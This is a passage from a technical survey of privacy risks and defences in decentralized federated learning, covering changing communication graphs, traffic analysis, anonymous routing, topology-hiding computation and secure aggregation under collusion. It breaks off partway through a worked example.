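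Changing the graph helped at every level of data unevenness but never fully made up for it. On Purchase-100, the best test accuracy fell from 77.4 percent with evenly spread data to 52.4 percent with very uneven data, and the attack succeeded more often throughout training. Touat and colleagues suggest grouping nodes with similar data or exchanging knowledge through public data, along with stronger protection.

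### Leakage from the early rounds

Touat and colleagues also examined whether the gap between a model's accuracy on training and unseen data predicts leakage. It roughly did on CIFAR-10, but on the other datasets, models with the same gap could leak very different amounts. During a Purchase-100 run, the gap peaked early and then narrowed, but the attack did not weaken to match. They conclude that the early peak largely determines how much the models leak later.

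This is their interpretation of the training curves. The accuracy gap may instead be a poor guide to leakage, as it was in the LiRA tests by Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues. To prevent early overfitting, Touat and colleagues suggest regularization (techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely), learning rates that change during training, and delayed averaging. If they are right, extra neighbours would be most useful in the first rounds, but they did not test a graph that starts dense and becomes sparser.

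They also combined changing graphs with noise on Purchase-100. A changing graph at ε = 50 gave a more accurate model and a weaker attack than a fixed graph at ε = 25. This is a useful experimental result, but the changing graph did not improve the guarantee, and neither ε gives a meaningful one. At ε = 50, the bound lets the odds change by a factor of more than 10²¹.

### More recipients, fewer copies each

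Because their attacker sees every model, Touat and colleagues measure how much each model leaks but not how many models a typical curious node would receive. Redrawing the links changes that number greatly. Take 100 nodes that each send their model to 8 others in each of 50 rounds. With random recipients, any other node has an 8/99 chance of receiving a given node's model in one round, so its chance of never receiving it is

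(91/99)^50 ≈ 0.015

About 98.5 percent of the other nodes therefore receive the model at least once.

| One node's model over 50 rounds | Fixed graph | Redrawn every round |
|---|---|---|
| Copies sent | 400 | 400 |
| Nodes that receive at least one | 8 | About 98 of 99 |
| Copies per recipient | 50 | About 4 |
| Chance that a curious node receives one, if 5% of nodes are curious | 34% | 99% |
| Rounds in which at least one of ten colluding nodes receives a copy | None or all 50 | About 29 |

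The last row assumes that the colluding nodes sit at random positions. On the fixed graph, there is a 41 percent chance that none of them has a link to the victim, and otherwise they receive its model every round. With redrawing, almost every node is exposed to the colluding group at some point, but the group misses a given node's model in about two rounds in five.

Whether redrawing neighbours helps depends on the attack. If a single model is enough to identify a record, as it may be for a canary, redrawing is worse, because nearly every node gets a chance to identify it. If the attacker has to combine evidence from many rounds, redrawing helps. When nodes add fresh noise in every round, 50 copies multiply the signal-to-noise ratio of a single copy by about 7, while 4 copies double it. A ratio of 0.5 per round would then become 3.5 for a fixed neighbour with 50 copies. For a random recipient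 with 4 copies it would be about 1, which corresponds to an ε of 4.4. About one in twenty recipients would get at least 8 copies, though.

The count also leaves out what recipients learn indirectly. El Mrini and colleagues reconstructed data from nodes that were not the attacker's neighbours, using a fixed W that the attacker knew. On a changing graph, the attacker would need the matrix for each round. Bellet and colleagues' accounting can handle this case by replacing the powers of W with products of the successive matrices, but they ran their experiments on fixed graphs. Koskela and Kulkarni assume a fixed W throughout. The formal privacy gain from redrawing can therefore be calculated, but these papers do not measure it. Sabater and colleagues' guarantee for cancelling noise can fail if nodes keep the same neighbours, and they see their theory as consistent with the findings of Touat and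 colleagues.

### Cutting nodes off from each other

A fixed graph also lets colluding nodes exploit their positions. *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning* proves that in any protocol that gives every node the exact sum of all nodes' gradients, colluding nodes can always learn the sum of the gradients within each group of honest nodes that they cut off from the others, even if the protocol hides everything else.

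The proof covers two honest groups, L and R, with only colluding nodes between them. The colluding nodes know every message they exchanged with L. They can simulate the protocol with made-up inputs for R, repeating this until the simulated messages match the real ones. The simulated output must then equal the real one. Subtracting their own inputs and the made-up ones from that output gives the sum of L's inputs. Subtracting that sum and their own inputs from the real total gives the sum of R's inputs.

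For a group of m honest nodes whose data follow a Gaussian distribution, the leakage about each node, measured as mutual information, is

½ · log(m/(m − 1)) ≈ 1/(2(m − 1))

A node in a group of two leaks more than six times as much as one in a group of ten.

The paper compares two types of network. In a Poisson network, most nodes have close to the average number of links. In a power-law network, a few hubs have many links and most nodes have few, so removing the hubs quickly breaks the network into small groups. The first test used random networks of both types with 10 nodes and 15 links. Each node trained an AlexNet image classifier on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker took over the best-connected nodes first. Averaged over 5,000 runs, membership inference from the group sums worked better on the power-law networks, and its success rose with the share of colluding nodes. In a second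 test, with 50 nodes and one image per node, gradient inversion produced worse images as the honest groups grew from 1 to 16 nodes. The images were especially poor when a group held two with the same label.

The bound describes a best case for privacy, because in plain D-PSGD colluding neighbours also receive individual models and so learn more than the group sums. The comparison is still relevant to hospitals, since a network of small clinics around a few large hospitals would resemble a power-law network.

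Redrawing the links at random removes the lasting hubs. On a fixed graph where a node has 8 neighbours, an attacker who knows the graph can surround the node by taking over those 8. If the node instead sends to 8 recipients drawn at random from 100 nodes, ten of which collude, the chance that all 8 recipients collude in a given round is about 1 in 4 billion. The paper tests only fixed graphs, so this advantage is calculated rather than measured. Repeated secure sums on changing graphs bring a separate risk.

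### Does redrawing hide the graph?

None of these papers tests whether an attacker can infer links that keep changing. An observer with every node's models could probably still infer some of the current links, because a single round of a large model gives the regression thousands of equations. The attack by Feng and colleagues would probably do worse than on a fixed graph, because changing neighbours mixes the models faster and makes them more alike, as happened on their dense graphs.

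Even if an attacker infers the graph correctly, that knowledge soon becomes less useful. An attacker who wants to poison a central node needs to know the next graph, and knowing the last one doesn't help predict it if the draws are independent. When every node is equally likely to draw every other, an attacker also can't learn from the links which hospitals work together, so there is less to hide.

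Even when neighbours change, one party may still know the whole graph. EL-Oracle's coordinator knows every link in every round. PeerSwap has to update the neighbours of both nodes that swap, so a central service that runs it would also know the graph. EL-Local needs no such party, because each node draws its own recipients and only the sender and recipient need to know about each draw. In the experiments, though, every node had a complete list of the other nodes. That is harmless in a consortium whose members are public, but may not be in an open network.

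Drawing neighbours at random also requires that any two nodes be able to exchange models. De Vos and colleagues assume this and argue that occasional barriers should do little harm as long as the network stays connected. Contracts are a different kind of barrier because they may allow a hospital to share models only with certain partners. The hospital could still draw a few of those partners at random each round, which de Vos and colleagues call a semi-dynamic arrangement, but this would gradually reveal its partners to anyone who can observe the links in each round. If a hospital has 12 partners and draws 4 per round, each partner has about a 98 percent chance of appearing within 10 rounds.

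## Hiding message traffic and the identity of senders

A network operator can identify a hospital's partners even when messages are encrypted, because it still sees the endpoints, timing and size of every message. Defences either hide the real messages among fake ones or send them by routes that conceal the sender.

### What encrypted traffic still shows

Model parameters usually take four bytes each, so a message is about 0.36 megabytes for a classifier with 90,000 parameters and about 46 megabytes for a ResNet-18 with 11.5 million. Encryption barely changes these sizes, so an observer can estimate the model's size from one message.

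Message timing can reveal how much data a node holds. A node receives its neighbours' models, trains, and sends its own, so the gap between receiving and sending is roughly its training time. If nodes make full passes over their data, a hospital that takes 40 seconds probably has about twice as many records as one with similar hardware that takes 20. Plain D-PSGD largely avoids this leak because every node trains on one batch of the same size. Nodes that make full passes could avoid it by sending at fixed times, but all nodes would then have to wait for the slowest one.

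Recent studies of such traffic have tried to identify the type of model being trained. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* describes a small test with the server and all its clients on one computer. A classifier was trained on 16 traffic recordings to distinguish convolutional networks, which usually process images, from recurrent networks, which process sequences. One version classified all 23 test recordings correctly, and two others misclassified one each.

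Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, moved the test to encrypted Wi-Fi, with three different client machines and an attacker at the access point. With five minutes of traffic, the attack's F1 was at least 0.98 for kinds of neural network it had seen in training and 0.88 to 0.91 for new ones. The convolutional networks trained on images and the recurrent ones on time series, so the classifier may have partly recognised the task rather than the type of network.

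Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026), in *FLINT*, showed that an attacker can distinguish types of neural network without seeing the data packets. A 5G base station broadcasts, unencrypted, which device may transmit, when and how much. From these broadcasts, the attack separated convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks with an average F1 of 0.930. The base station gives a device a new temporary identifier whenever it reconnects, but the attack links the identifiers by timing. Two identifiers active at once must belong to different devices, while one that appears just after another falls silent probably belongs to the same device. The test involved only three devices, but linking identifiers by timing also threatens defences such as Shatter, in which nodes send under several names.

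All three studies used a central server. In decentralized training, hiding the type of model matters little because every participant already knows it. The links between participants are more sensitive, and an operator can find them without a classifier.

### Three attacks on the pattern of communication

Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025) tried to learn about the nodes' data from such patterns, and proposed a defence called structural noise. The attacks in the table and this defence come from the first version of their paper, *Network Structures as an Attack Surface*, which they have since rewritten and retitled *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*. The last column gives the largest further reduction in each attack's success when structural noise was combined with other defences.

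| What the attacker uses | Reported success | Largest further reduction |
|---|---|---|
| How often each pair of nodes communicates | 84.1% | 34.0% |
| How far each update moves the model | 65.0% | 14.1% |
| Each node's position in the graph | 47.2% | 51.4% |

Encryption stops an outsider from carrying out the attack on updates. The attack on position depends on knowing the graph and on a node's place in it being related to its data.

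The success rate of 84.1 percent does not show that the attack on communication revealed anything about the data. The attack sorts the nodes into groups, and its score is the share of nodes in the largest group, calculated without comparing the groups with the nodes' real data. Suppose the attack sorts ten hospitals into three groups at random. One group must contain at least four of them, so the score is at least 40 percent. In general, with k groups, the largest holds at least 1/k of the nodes. Rangwala and colleagues use 30 percent as the threshold for an effective attack, so with two or three groups every possible result passes. The first version does not state k, so readers cannot tell how much of the score is automatic.

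A higher score can mean that the attacker knows less. An attack that puts 84 of 100 hospitals in the same group has failed to tell those 84 apart. If a perfect defence made every pair of nodes appear to communicate equally often, the attacker would have no basis for separating the nodes, and putting them all in one group would score 100 percent. A fall in this score is therefore not evidence that a defence works.

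With structural noise, nodes send 10 to 30 percent extra dummy messages, shift the timing of messages at random (jitter), and rescale their updates. When added to differential privacy, these changes lowered the attacks' success by a further 12.5 percent. The reduction was 40.9 percent when the system also used subsampling, in which only a random part of the federation or its data contributes to each round. These reductions have the same problems as the scores, at least for the attack on communication. Even at face value, cutting 84.1 by 34 percent leaves about 55, well above the threshold of 30.

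Rangwala and colleagues did not test how structural noise affects model accuracy. Dummy messages and small delays should have little effect, because they do not change the models. Rescaling does change training, because it acts like a learning rate that varies randomly from node to node. If the recipients know the scale and undo it, training is unaffected, but a curious recipient can then remove this noise too.

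### How much dummy traffic would hide a link

On the four-node ring, each linked pair exchanges two messages per round and the two unlinked pairs exchange none. The table compares ways of adding dummy messages.

| Dummy messages | Linked pair, per round | Unlinked pair, per round | Extra traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| In proportion to real traffic | 2.6 | 0 | 30% |
| Spread evenly over all pairs | 2.4 | 0.4 | 30% |
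| Only on unlinked pairs, until all are equal | 2 | 2 | 50% |

If nodes add dummy messages in proportion to the real traffic on each link, unused links carry no messages and the whole graph remains visible. Spreading the dummy messages over all pairs of nodes is better, but linked pairs would still stand out. After 50 rounds, a linked pair would have exchanged about 120 messages and an unlinked pair about 20. Only the method in the last row of the table hides the links.

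Random dummy messages and delays do not by themselves hide a traffic pattern. Suppose one link carries 10 messages and another carries 20, and each gets a random number of dummies from 0 to 3. The totals are harder to predict exactly, so their entropy is higher, but the first link always carries 10 to 13 messages and the second 20 to 23, so an observer can still tell them apart. Timing jitter has a similar weakness because it averages out. If random delays have a standard deviation of 5 seconds, their average over 100 rounds is uncertain by only about half a second, so a consistent difference of 2 seconds remains visible.

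Complete cover, in which every node sends traffic to every other node, is practical on a tiny ring but not on a large, sparse graph. With n nodes and r neighbours each, it multiplies the traffic by (n − 1)/r. For 100 nodes with six neighbours each, the factor is 16.5, which raises the traffic for training a ResNet-18 from about 28 to about 455 gigabytes per round. Nodes with enough bandwidth for this could instead train on a complete graph, which has no secret links, but every node would then see every model unless secure aggregation protected it.

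A compromise that uses less bandwidth would be for each node to pick six decoy partners and send them dummy messages of the same size and at the same time as the real ones. This would double traffic. An observer could rule out 87 of the 99 other nodes, but there would still be 924 ways to choose the six real neighbours from the remaining 12. The decoys would have to stay the same throughout training, because if nodes redrew them every round while keeping their real neighbours, an observer could soon identify the real ones as the only partners that always appear.

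Even perfect cover traffic protects only against an observer who cannot read the models. An attacker who obtains the models can still try to infer links between participants from their contents, as Feng and colleagues did.

### What the later versions found

Rangwala and colleagues rewrote the paper twice, and the later versions use better tests and propose a different defence. In the intermediate version, they trained an attack on simulated federations to estimate the share of sensitive classes in each node's data. They compared its error with the error from guessing the average share for every node, a kind of check the first version lacked.

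In a synthetic federation of 50 nodes with a hierarchical graph, an attacker who knew each node's position ranked the nodes no better than chance. An attacker who knew each node's organisational group ranked all 50 perfectly when the group fully determined the data and the attacker had trained on federations built the same way. When data and group were unrelated, the attacker did no better than the simple guess. The attack also failed on real records from four heart clinics, where the simulated federations divided the data differently from the real one. All these tests included noise for differential privacy, so they do not show what an attacker would learn from unprotected updates.

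An attacker who knows a hospital's region and what patients in that region are like can guess the hospital's data profile without seeing any messages. Dummy traffic and noise cannot prevent this, because the attacker's information does not come from training.

Both later versions use Fulcrum, a defence that gives nodes different amounts of noise. In the latest version, hospitals report to regional servers, and an observer above them sees only each region's total. A hospital in a region of four is also protected by the noise of the other three, so its noise needs only half the standard deviation of that of a hospital alone in its region. With one region of each kind, this cuts the total noise variance from 5 units to 2. At ε = 0.99, Fulcrum raised accuracy by up to 14.84 points on images and 12.16 on text over giving all nodes equal noise with the same worst-case guarantee. It made no difference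 when all regions were equally exposed.

Its intermediate version had a privacy bound that was much too optimistic. The bound was based on how far one record can move an average over a batch of 64, but the secret, a hospital's mix of diagnoses, depends on all the hospital's records. The latest version accounts for a change in the node's whole dataset, which makes the noise-dependent part of the bound about 16,000 times larger at the same noise level.

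Fulcrum is of little use in decentralized training. It reduces the noise each hospital adds to its update, but that noise is the only protection against the regional server, which sees each update separately. In plain D-PSGD, every neighbour is in the same position as that server.

### Relays that hide the sender

Onion routing, the method behind the Tor network, hides which machine is talking to which. The sender chooses a few relays and wraps the message in one layer of encryption for each. Each relay removes its layer, which reveals only where to send the message next. The first relay can identify the sender and the last can identify the recipient, but neither can identify both.

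An operator who watches both ends of the relay path can still match messages by size and timing, especially when a 46-megabyte message enters the first relay and one of the same size leaves the last soon afterwards. Shuvo and Hossain's papers cite earlier work that identified websites from Tor traffic in a broadly similar way.

Mix networks hide which nodes send messages to each other. Each relay waits until it has messages from many senders, makes them all the same size and forwards them in random order. Federated training suits this method unusually well, because in a synchronous round all nodes send messages of equal size at about the same time. On the four-node ring, an observer sees each node send two messages and receive two, which fits all three possible rings.

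On an irregular graph, the same observer learns how many neighbours each node has, and so can still identify hubs. It learns more when a node fails. If node 3 goes offline, nodes 2 and 4 each receive one message fewer in that round, which shows that node 3 is linked to them. The relays can prevent this only by delivering dummies in place of the missing messages. A message routed through three relays crosses the network four times, so a round of the 100-node example takes about 110 gigabytes. That is four times the normal traffic but only a quarter of the traffic that complete cover requires.

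Hiding senders from the operator is easier than hiding them from the recipients. On a fixed graph, a node knows its neighbours because it sends its own model to them. If relays shuffle the models it receives, a node with six neighbours knows that they sent the six models, but not which neighbour sent which model. With random recipients, as in epidemic learning, a model could come from any other node, so there are many more possible senders.

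A model sent without its sender's name still carries traces of the sender's data, as the tests of Shatter with unnamed whole models showed. A curious neighbour on a fixed graph could also sort unnamed models into one series per sender. Confidently identifying the sender of one model would then reveal who sent the whole series.

### An encrypted random walk

Egger, Lage and colleagues (2025), in *Source Anonymity for Private Random Walk Decentralized Learning*, hide the sender when a single copy of the model moves from node to node. In ordinary random-walk training, a node that passes the model to a neighbour and receives it straight back can subtract the two versions to get the neighbour's exact update. Their scheme prevents this by separating training from forwarding:

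1. The node that holds the model trains it and secretly chooses a destination, which must not be a direct neighbour.
2. It encrypts the model with the destination's public key and sends it to a random neighbour.
3. Each node that receives the encrypted model passes it on at random, without being able to read it.
4. When the model happens to reach its destination, that node decrypts it, trains it and chooses the next destination.

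The destination reads the exact model but does not know who trained it last, although it may be able to guess from how long the model took to arrive. Egger and colleagues therefore choose the probability of each destination so that all possible senders look equally likely to the destination. Their analysis uses random regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours and the links are otherwise random. On such graphs, the likely travel time depends only on the distance between two nodes, and formulas for it already exist. If A(ℓ) nodes lie at distance ℓ, the sender chooses that distance with probability roughly proportional to A(ℓ), corrected for travel time.

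Anonymity can be measured by entropy, which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely. In an example with 300 nodes and destinations two to six links away, the maximum is ln 5, or about 1.61. The 5 is the number of possible distances. Well over a hundred nodes lie at those distances, so the anonymity is better than it would be with only five candidate nodes.

A destination can also record when it last held the model. If the encrypted model passed through it eight steps ago, the model must have travelled to the sender and back within those steps, so the sender is at most four links away. Egger and colleagues therefore choose the probabilities to suit a typical return time. In their example, anonymity stays close to the maximum with a probability of about 90 percent, but it is weaker when the model returns unusually quickly.

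The scheme is very slow. By the paper's formulas, the model needs about N(c − 1)/(c − 2) steps to find a distant destination among N nodes with c neighbours each. The paper's example has 300 nodes, which gives about 600 steps with three neighbours and 450 with four. Ordinary random-walk training updates the model at every step, whereas this scheme needs all of those steps for one update. For a ResNet-18, each update would require 21 to 28 gigabytes of traffic, about as much as a full round of D-PSGD in which 100 nodes with six neighbours each all train.

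Collusion is a serious weakness. Egger and colleagues describe no step that alters the encrypted model as nodes relay it, so it looks the same until a node decrypts it. Suppose a curious node passes an encrypted model to node 5, and a colluding node then receives a different one from node 5. The two colluding nodes then know that node 5 has just trained. If the destination also colludes, it can recognise the message it decrypts as node 5's and test the model for node 5's records. Relays could prevent this by re-encrypting the message at each step in a way that the destination can still undo, but that would need a different kind of encryption. A network operator can also look for the node that pauses to train before forwarding the model.

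Egger and colleagues calculated the scheme's anonymity but did not train or attack a model. They suggest combining the scheme with noise, and reason that nodes might need less noise because an attacker who does not know the sender has trouble combining several observations of the same node. This is plausible, but it does not by itself give a smaller ε, because the worst-case attacker in a standard differential privacy guarantee might not need to know who the sender is.

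### Computing without revealing the graph

Topology-hiding computation is a stricter cryptographic notion. Its protocols let parties on an incomplete graph compute a function of their private inputs, while each learns only the result and its own links. The definition uses a hypothetical trusted party that tells each node who its neighbours are, collects the inputs and returns the results. A protocol hides the graph if colluding nodes learn nothing from the real messages that they could not have worked out from what the trusted party tells them.

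Hiding a message's sender is difficult because ordinary forwarding reveals distances. If a message takes five steps to arrive, its sender is probably five links away. One solution uses encrypted random walks to compute a logical OR, which is 1 if at least one node's input is 1. In each step, a node adds its input to each encrypted message, adds a layer of encryption, and forwards the message over a randomly chosen link. When the walk ends, the message returns along the same path and each node removes its layer. A node sees only a steady flow of random-looking messages on its links, whatever the structure of the rest of the graph.

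An OR suits random walks because visiting a node twice does not change the result, whereas a sum would count that node's input twice. To compute an average, the nodes therefore use the OR to broadcast messages and run a second secure protocol over these broadcasts.

Such protocols exist for every connected graph, under standard cryptographic assumptions, if the nodes are honest but curious. Crashes are harder to handle, because if a node crashes and the others still get a result, an observer learns that the graph stays connected without it.

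This method requires far more communication and computation than ordinary training. A random walk on a ring of ten nodes takes 45 steps on average to visit them all, and it must continue much longer to be almost certain of reaching every node. On the worst graphs, the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Each walk computes an OR for a single bit, while a ResNet-18 contains about 368 million bits. Every step also requires encryption. Nodes can process many bits at once, which saves time but does not reduce traffic. None of the defences described so far uses this method.

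Boyle, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Must the Communication Graph of MPC Protocols be an Expander?*, give a further reason to hide who communicates with whom. They study secure computation in which any two parties can communicate but each contacts only a few, which the protocol chooses as it runs. An attacker who can take over parties during the protocol and see which honest ones communicate can isolate an honest party by taking over those around it. Some protocols therefore assume hidden channels, whose traffic the attacker cannot see. They also point out that when the links depend on the inputs, the shape of the graph can reveal information about those inputs, even to a party that receives no message about them. Rangwala and colleagues' attack on communication relies on a similar effect, which disappears if nodes follow a schedule that does not depend on their data.

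Topology-hiding computation protects the graph only if the result does not reveal it. Four nodes with the models 9, 0, 6 and 3 can form three different rings. Each row of the table shows the new models after one step of averaging with neighbours.

| Ring | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2–3–4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 1–3–2–4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
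| 1–2–4–3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

The average of all four models is the same on every graph, so a protocol that returns only this average can hide the graph completely. Averaging with neighbours gives different results on each ring, so anyone who learns the models before and after the step can identify the ring.

A single curious node learns less, but the leak grows each round. Its first result depends only on its own neighbours, whom it already knows, but its second also depends on their links. On the first ring, node 1 would hold 5 after two steps without training. If node 4 had no link to node 3 and kept that weight for itself, node 1 would hold about 4.67 instead. No cryptographic protocol that returns these values to node 1 can hide the difference.

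To hide its graph this way, a federation must therefore compute the exact global average in every round. A few steps of averaging with neighbours are not enough, because the remaining differences between the nodes' models depend on the graph. With exact averaging, training proceeds as it would with a server that averages every node's model, and the graph only carries messages.

Topology-hiding protocols are also not designed to protect against the network operator. Their messages travel only over real links, so an operator who sees all the traffic can work out the whole graph unless dummy messages or a mix network hide the links.

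## Secure aggregation among neighbours

Secure aggregation has a narrower aim than topology-hiding computation. It lets a node learn only the weighted sum of its neighbours' models, not the individual models that most attacks on plain D-PSGD use. The resulting average is the same as in plain D-PSGD, apart from rounding.

### Masks that cancel exactly

On the four-node ring, node 1 normally receives 0 from node 2 and 3 from node 4. Suppose that nodes 2 and 4 secretly agree on a random number, 61, called a mask. Node 2 adds the mask to its value and node 4 subtracts it from its own, both using arithmetic that wraps around at 100, as a clock wraps around at 12. Node 1 then receives 61 and 42. These add up to 103, which wraps around to 3, the correct sum. Node 1 adds its own 9, divides by 3 and gets 4, as before.

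The mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so each message alone reveals nothing. These masks hide a model completely and cancel as soon as the recipient adds the messages, whereas the cancelling noise in DECOR only blurs a model and usually takes several rounds to cancel. If the mixing weights differ, each sender multiplies its model by its weight before masking the result.

Researchers first developed secure aggregation for training with a server. According to *DisAgg* (2026), in the original 2017 protocol every pair of participants agrees on a key and expands a short seed into a mask as long as the model. The server's work grows with the square of the number of participants, N, mostly because of handling dropouts. In a 2020 successor, each participant shares masks with only a few others, which reduces this work to the order of N log N.

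A mask cancels only if the same recipient gets both halves. A server receives every message, but a node in a decentralized network receives only its neighbours' messages, so the masks on a message depend on the recipient's other neighbours. On a ring of six, for example, node 2 sends its model to nodes 1 and 3. Node 1's other neighbour is node 6, and node 3's is node 4. Node 2 therefore needs a mask shared with node 6 for its message to node 1, and a mask shared with node 4 for its message to node 3.

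*Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea with a protocol called CESAR, which also lets nodes save traffic by sending only some of their parameters. Two nodes can mask only the parameters that both of them send, so a node drops any parameter with fewer than s masks, where s is a protocol setting. On models with up to 124 million parameters, CESAR was as accurate as unprotected training that sent the same share of parameters, but used 7 to 35 percent more communication.

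If node 4 disconnects before sending, node 1 is left with 61, which it cannot use. In CESAR, the recipient then leaves out the parameters that the missing node would have sent. This reduced accuracy by 0.36 percent when 10 percent of nodes dropped out.

Ghavamipour, Zhao and Turkmen (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning*, handle dropouts with secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces so that any sufficiently large group of pieces can restore it. Suppose one node holds 5 and picks the line 5 + 2x, and another holds 7 and picks 7 + 3x. They send nodes 1, 2 and 3 the heights of their lines at x = 1, 2 and 3:

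| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Piece of 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Sum of the pieces | 17 | 22 | 27 |

Any two of the sums determine the line 12 + 5x, whose value at x = 0 is the total, 12, so the total can still be recovered if one of the three nodes drops out. In practice, the slopes are random and the arithmetic is modular, so a single piece reveals nothing. Sharing every parameter this way takes a lot of communication, which Ghavamipour and colleagues reduce by packing several numbers into one set of pieces. They assume that most nodes are honest and that every node in a group has a link to every other.

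### Two sums that reveal one model

Suppose three nodes hold the values 5, 7 and 9. One curious node has all three as neighbours and learns their sum, 21. Another has only the first two as neighbours and learns their sum, 12. If the two curious nodes collude, they can subtract 12 from 21 to recover the third node's value, 9. They don't need to break any cryptography, because each uses only the sum it was meant to receive.

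A colluding node with only one honest neighbour can recover that neighbour's model from a single sum by subtracting the other colluders' models. On the four-node ring, suppose nodes 1 and 2 collude. Node 1 learns that its neighbours' models add up to 3, and node 2's model is 0, so node 4's must be 3. Node 2 learns a sum of 15 and subtracts node 1's 9, which leaves 6 for node 3. If nodes 1 and 3 collude instead, they learn the same sum twice and cannot separate the models of nodes 2 and 4.

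Pasquini and colleagues show that an attacker who controls two nodes and can choose their neighbours can recover any victim's contribution by subtracting one node's sum from the other's. One node links to the victim and some other nodes, and the second links to the same other nodes but not to the victim. The attack would work even if tamper-proof hardware computed the sums.

On a complete graph, both nodes would receive the same sum. But if the protocol can finish with one participant missing, the second node can pretend that the victim disconnected and ask for the sum without it. An honest-but-curious node would not lie like this, but it could still use the version of the attack with different neighbours, which requires no lying.

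Requiring each sum to include more nodes does not stop colluding recipients from recovering a node's value by comparing their sums. Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues write that a masking requirement of s stops any group of up to s colluding nodes from finding an exact parameter, but this is false for such recipients. Suppose s is 2 and four nodes hold 5, 7, 9 and 4. One colluding node has all four as neighbours and learns their sum, 25. Another has only the first three and learns 21. Subtracting gives the fourth node's value, 4, even though every message carried at least two masks. The requirement does protect a node from a different attack, in which colluding senders know some of its masks.

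Pasquini and colleagues conclude that using secure aggregation safely pushes a federation towards a fully connected graph. One reason is the subtraction, and another is local generalization, because a sum over a few neighbours is still biased towards their data. If nodes also add noise, each must add more when fewer nodes contribute to the sum.

A complete graph of 100 nodes requires 9,900 model messages per round, compared with 600 when each node has six neighbours, and the cryptography adds further overhead. Pasquini and colleagues see no remaining reason to decentralize with that much overhead. They also doubt that a federation could enforce a safer sparse graph. Nodes that choose their own neighbours are unlikely to form such a graph, and a coordinator powerful enough to impose a graph could design it for its own benefit.

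### Exact recovery needs cycles

Dekker, Erkin and Conti (2023), in *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning*, ask how many colluding nodes it takes to recover a value from many such sums. In their model, each node wakes at random times, learns the sum of its neighbours' values, and then changes its own value. Each value stays the same until its owner wakes again, so colluding nodes can combine sums from different times.

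Every sum is a linear equation. Suppose three colluding nodes learn these:

- x₁ + x₂ = 7
- x₁ + x₃ = 13
- x₂ + x₃ = 8

The three sums together count each value twice, so the three values add up to 14. Subtracting the last sum gives x₁ = 6, and then x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 7. A rule against sums that differ by a single node would not have prevented this. Dekker and colleagues prove that row reduction, the textbook method for solving such equations, finds every value that the colluding nodes can recover exactly.

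One study generated random patterns of links between colluding nodes and honest neighbours, excluding trivial cases with only one honest neighbour. Three colluding nodes with 15 honest neighbours recovered at least one value in 11.0 percent of patterns. Where recovery was possible, it took an average of 8.8 sums per colluding node, while training often runs for thousands of rounds. The size of the rest of the network made no difference.

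Dekker and colleagues deliberately gave every pattern of links equal weight, so the 11 percent is not the risk in any particular network. In a large, sparse network, three randomly placed nodes would rarely share enough neighbours. The figure fits a small consortium better, because neighbourhoods there inevitably overlap.

The main theorem is that k colluding nodes cannot recover any value exactly if the graph's shortest cycle has more than 2k links. In a graph with no cycles, no number of colluding nodes can do so.

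This follows from the graph that links the colluding nodes whose sums enter the calculation to their honest neighbours. If this graph has no cycle, at least two of its nodes have a single link. These nodes must be honest, because each colluding node has at least two honest neighbours. Each of their values appears in only one of the sums, so no other sum can cancel it. At least two unknown values therefore remain, and the colluding nodes can never isolate one.

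Recovery therefore requires a cycle that alternates between colluding and honest nodes, and with k colluding nodes such a cycle has at most 2k links. In the example with 5, 7 and 9, the two curious nodes share two neighbours, which makes a cycle of four links. For repeated sums, the proof merges all of a node's successive values into one.

A shortest cycle of 25 links protects against 12 colluding nodes. But a graph of 50 nodes can avoid shorter cycles only if it has about 50 links, which leaves a typical node with two neighbours. Removing short cycles to stop the cleverer attack therefore makes it common for a colluding node to have a single honest neighbour, the case the theorem excludes. On a ring of 50, the theorem covers up to 24 colluding nodes, provided that each has two honest neighbours or none. If two adjacent nodes collude, each has exactly one honest neighbour and recovers its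 model immediately. With five colluding nodes in random positions, the chance that two of them are adjacent is about 36 percent.

Removing short cycles also slows convergence. Dekker and colleagues took random graphs of 50 nodes and removed links from short cycles until the shortest remaining cycle reached a chosen length. The nodes then averaged random numbers between 0 and 50 until they agreed to within 1. This took more rounds the longer the shortest cycle was, and the increase levelled off only once no cycles remained. Dekker and colleagues think the slowdown may be excessive for some applications, and they know of no communication-efficient way for nodes to lengthen cycles themselves. They tested only averaging, so the effect on model accuracy is unknown.

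### Repeated sums and changing neighbours

A single curious node whose neighbours never change cannot recover any one neighbour's value from its own sums, however many it collects, unless it has only one neighbour. Every sum includes each neighbour's value once, so any combination of sums gives all neighbours equal weight.

This protection fails when a node's neighbours change. A node that sums over two different sets of neighbours learns as much as two colluding nodes with one set each. The dynamic graphs that reduce membership leakage have this problem, because redrawing the links gives one curious node many different sums.

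In plain D-PSGD, every node trains in every round, so the models change between rounds and sums from different rounds do not combine exactly. Late in training, though, the models change very little. In a federation of ten hospitals with changing links, a curious hospital could then collect nine independent sums and solve for approximations of the other nine models. Their accuracy, which none of these papers measures, would depend on how much the models changed while the hospital collected the sums. Asynchronous training, in which a slow node may keep the same model while others update theirs, is closer to the case where sums combine exactly.

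### Sums with unknown members

Dekker and colleagues assume that colluding nodes know who contributed to each sum and that all the weights are equal. A protocol could hide both the contributors and the weights, but Yu and colleagues show in *When Topology Betrays Privacy* that colluding nodes can sometimes recover the weights and the models together.

Take the nodes with 5, 7 and 9 again, and give each model a second parameter, so that the models are (5, 2), (7, 0) and (9, 4). Four colluding nodes receive sums without knowing whose models they contain:

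| Colluding node | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 14 | 6 |
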